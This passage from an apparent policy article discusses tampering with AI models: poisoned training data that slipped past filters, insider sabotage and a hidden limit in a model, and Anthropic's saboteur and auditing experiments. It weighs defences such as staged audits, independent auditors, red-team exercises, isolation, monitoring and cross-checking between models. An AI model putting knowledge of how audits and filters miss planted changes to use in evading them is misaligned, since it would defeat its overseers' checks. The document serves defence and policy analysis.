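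Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which some poisoned data got past filters even when the filters' designers knew exactly how the attack worked. An insider could also replace a good filter with a worse one, so Banerjee and Aarne want two-person approval for any change to the filters.

One recommendation is to audit a model at every stage of training, with access to its data and internals, instead of only at the end. This would narrow down when a bad change happened, and therefore who might have made it. Who does the auditing also matters. Anthropic's staff both built and audited the models in the saboteur experiment, which is fine for an experiment but would be a weakness in a real investigation, where the culprit might be the auditor's colleague or boss. A company's auditors also have little reason to report a change that their managers approved, such as the hidden limit in Fable 5.

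Independent auditors would avoid this problem if companies gave them enough access. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors suggest that companies will be reluctant. One legitimate reason is that any outsider who can examine a model's data and internals might leak them. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the American government organise exercises in which private security firms try to poison leading models and intelligence agencies test the companies' defences.

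Exercises like these could also measure how often auditors find a planted change, and without that figure it's hard to know what a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has tampered with a model, and that the auditors never raise a false alarm:

| Share of hidden changes the audit finds | Chance of tampering after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
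| 95% | 0.6% |

An audit as weak as a single one of Anthropic's agents would hardly change anyone's mind.

Because no audit can yet rule out tampering, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend precautions for using a model that may have been tampered with. Operators can keep the model in an isolated environment, give it only narrow tasks and monitor what it does. A government can buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work, since a faction inside one company is unlikely to have corrupted the other companies' models.
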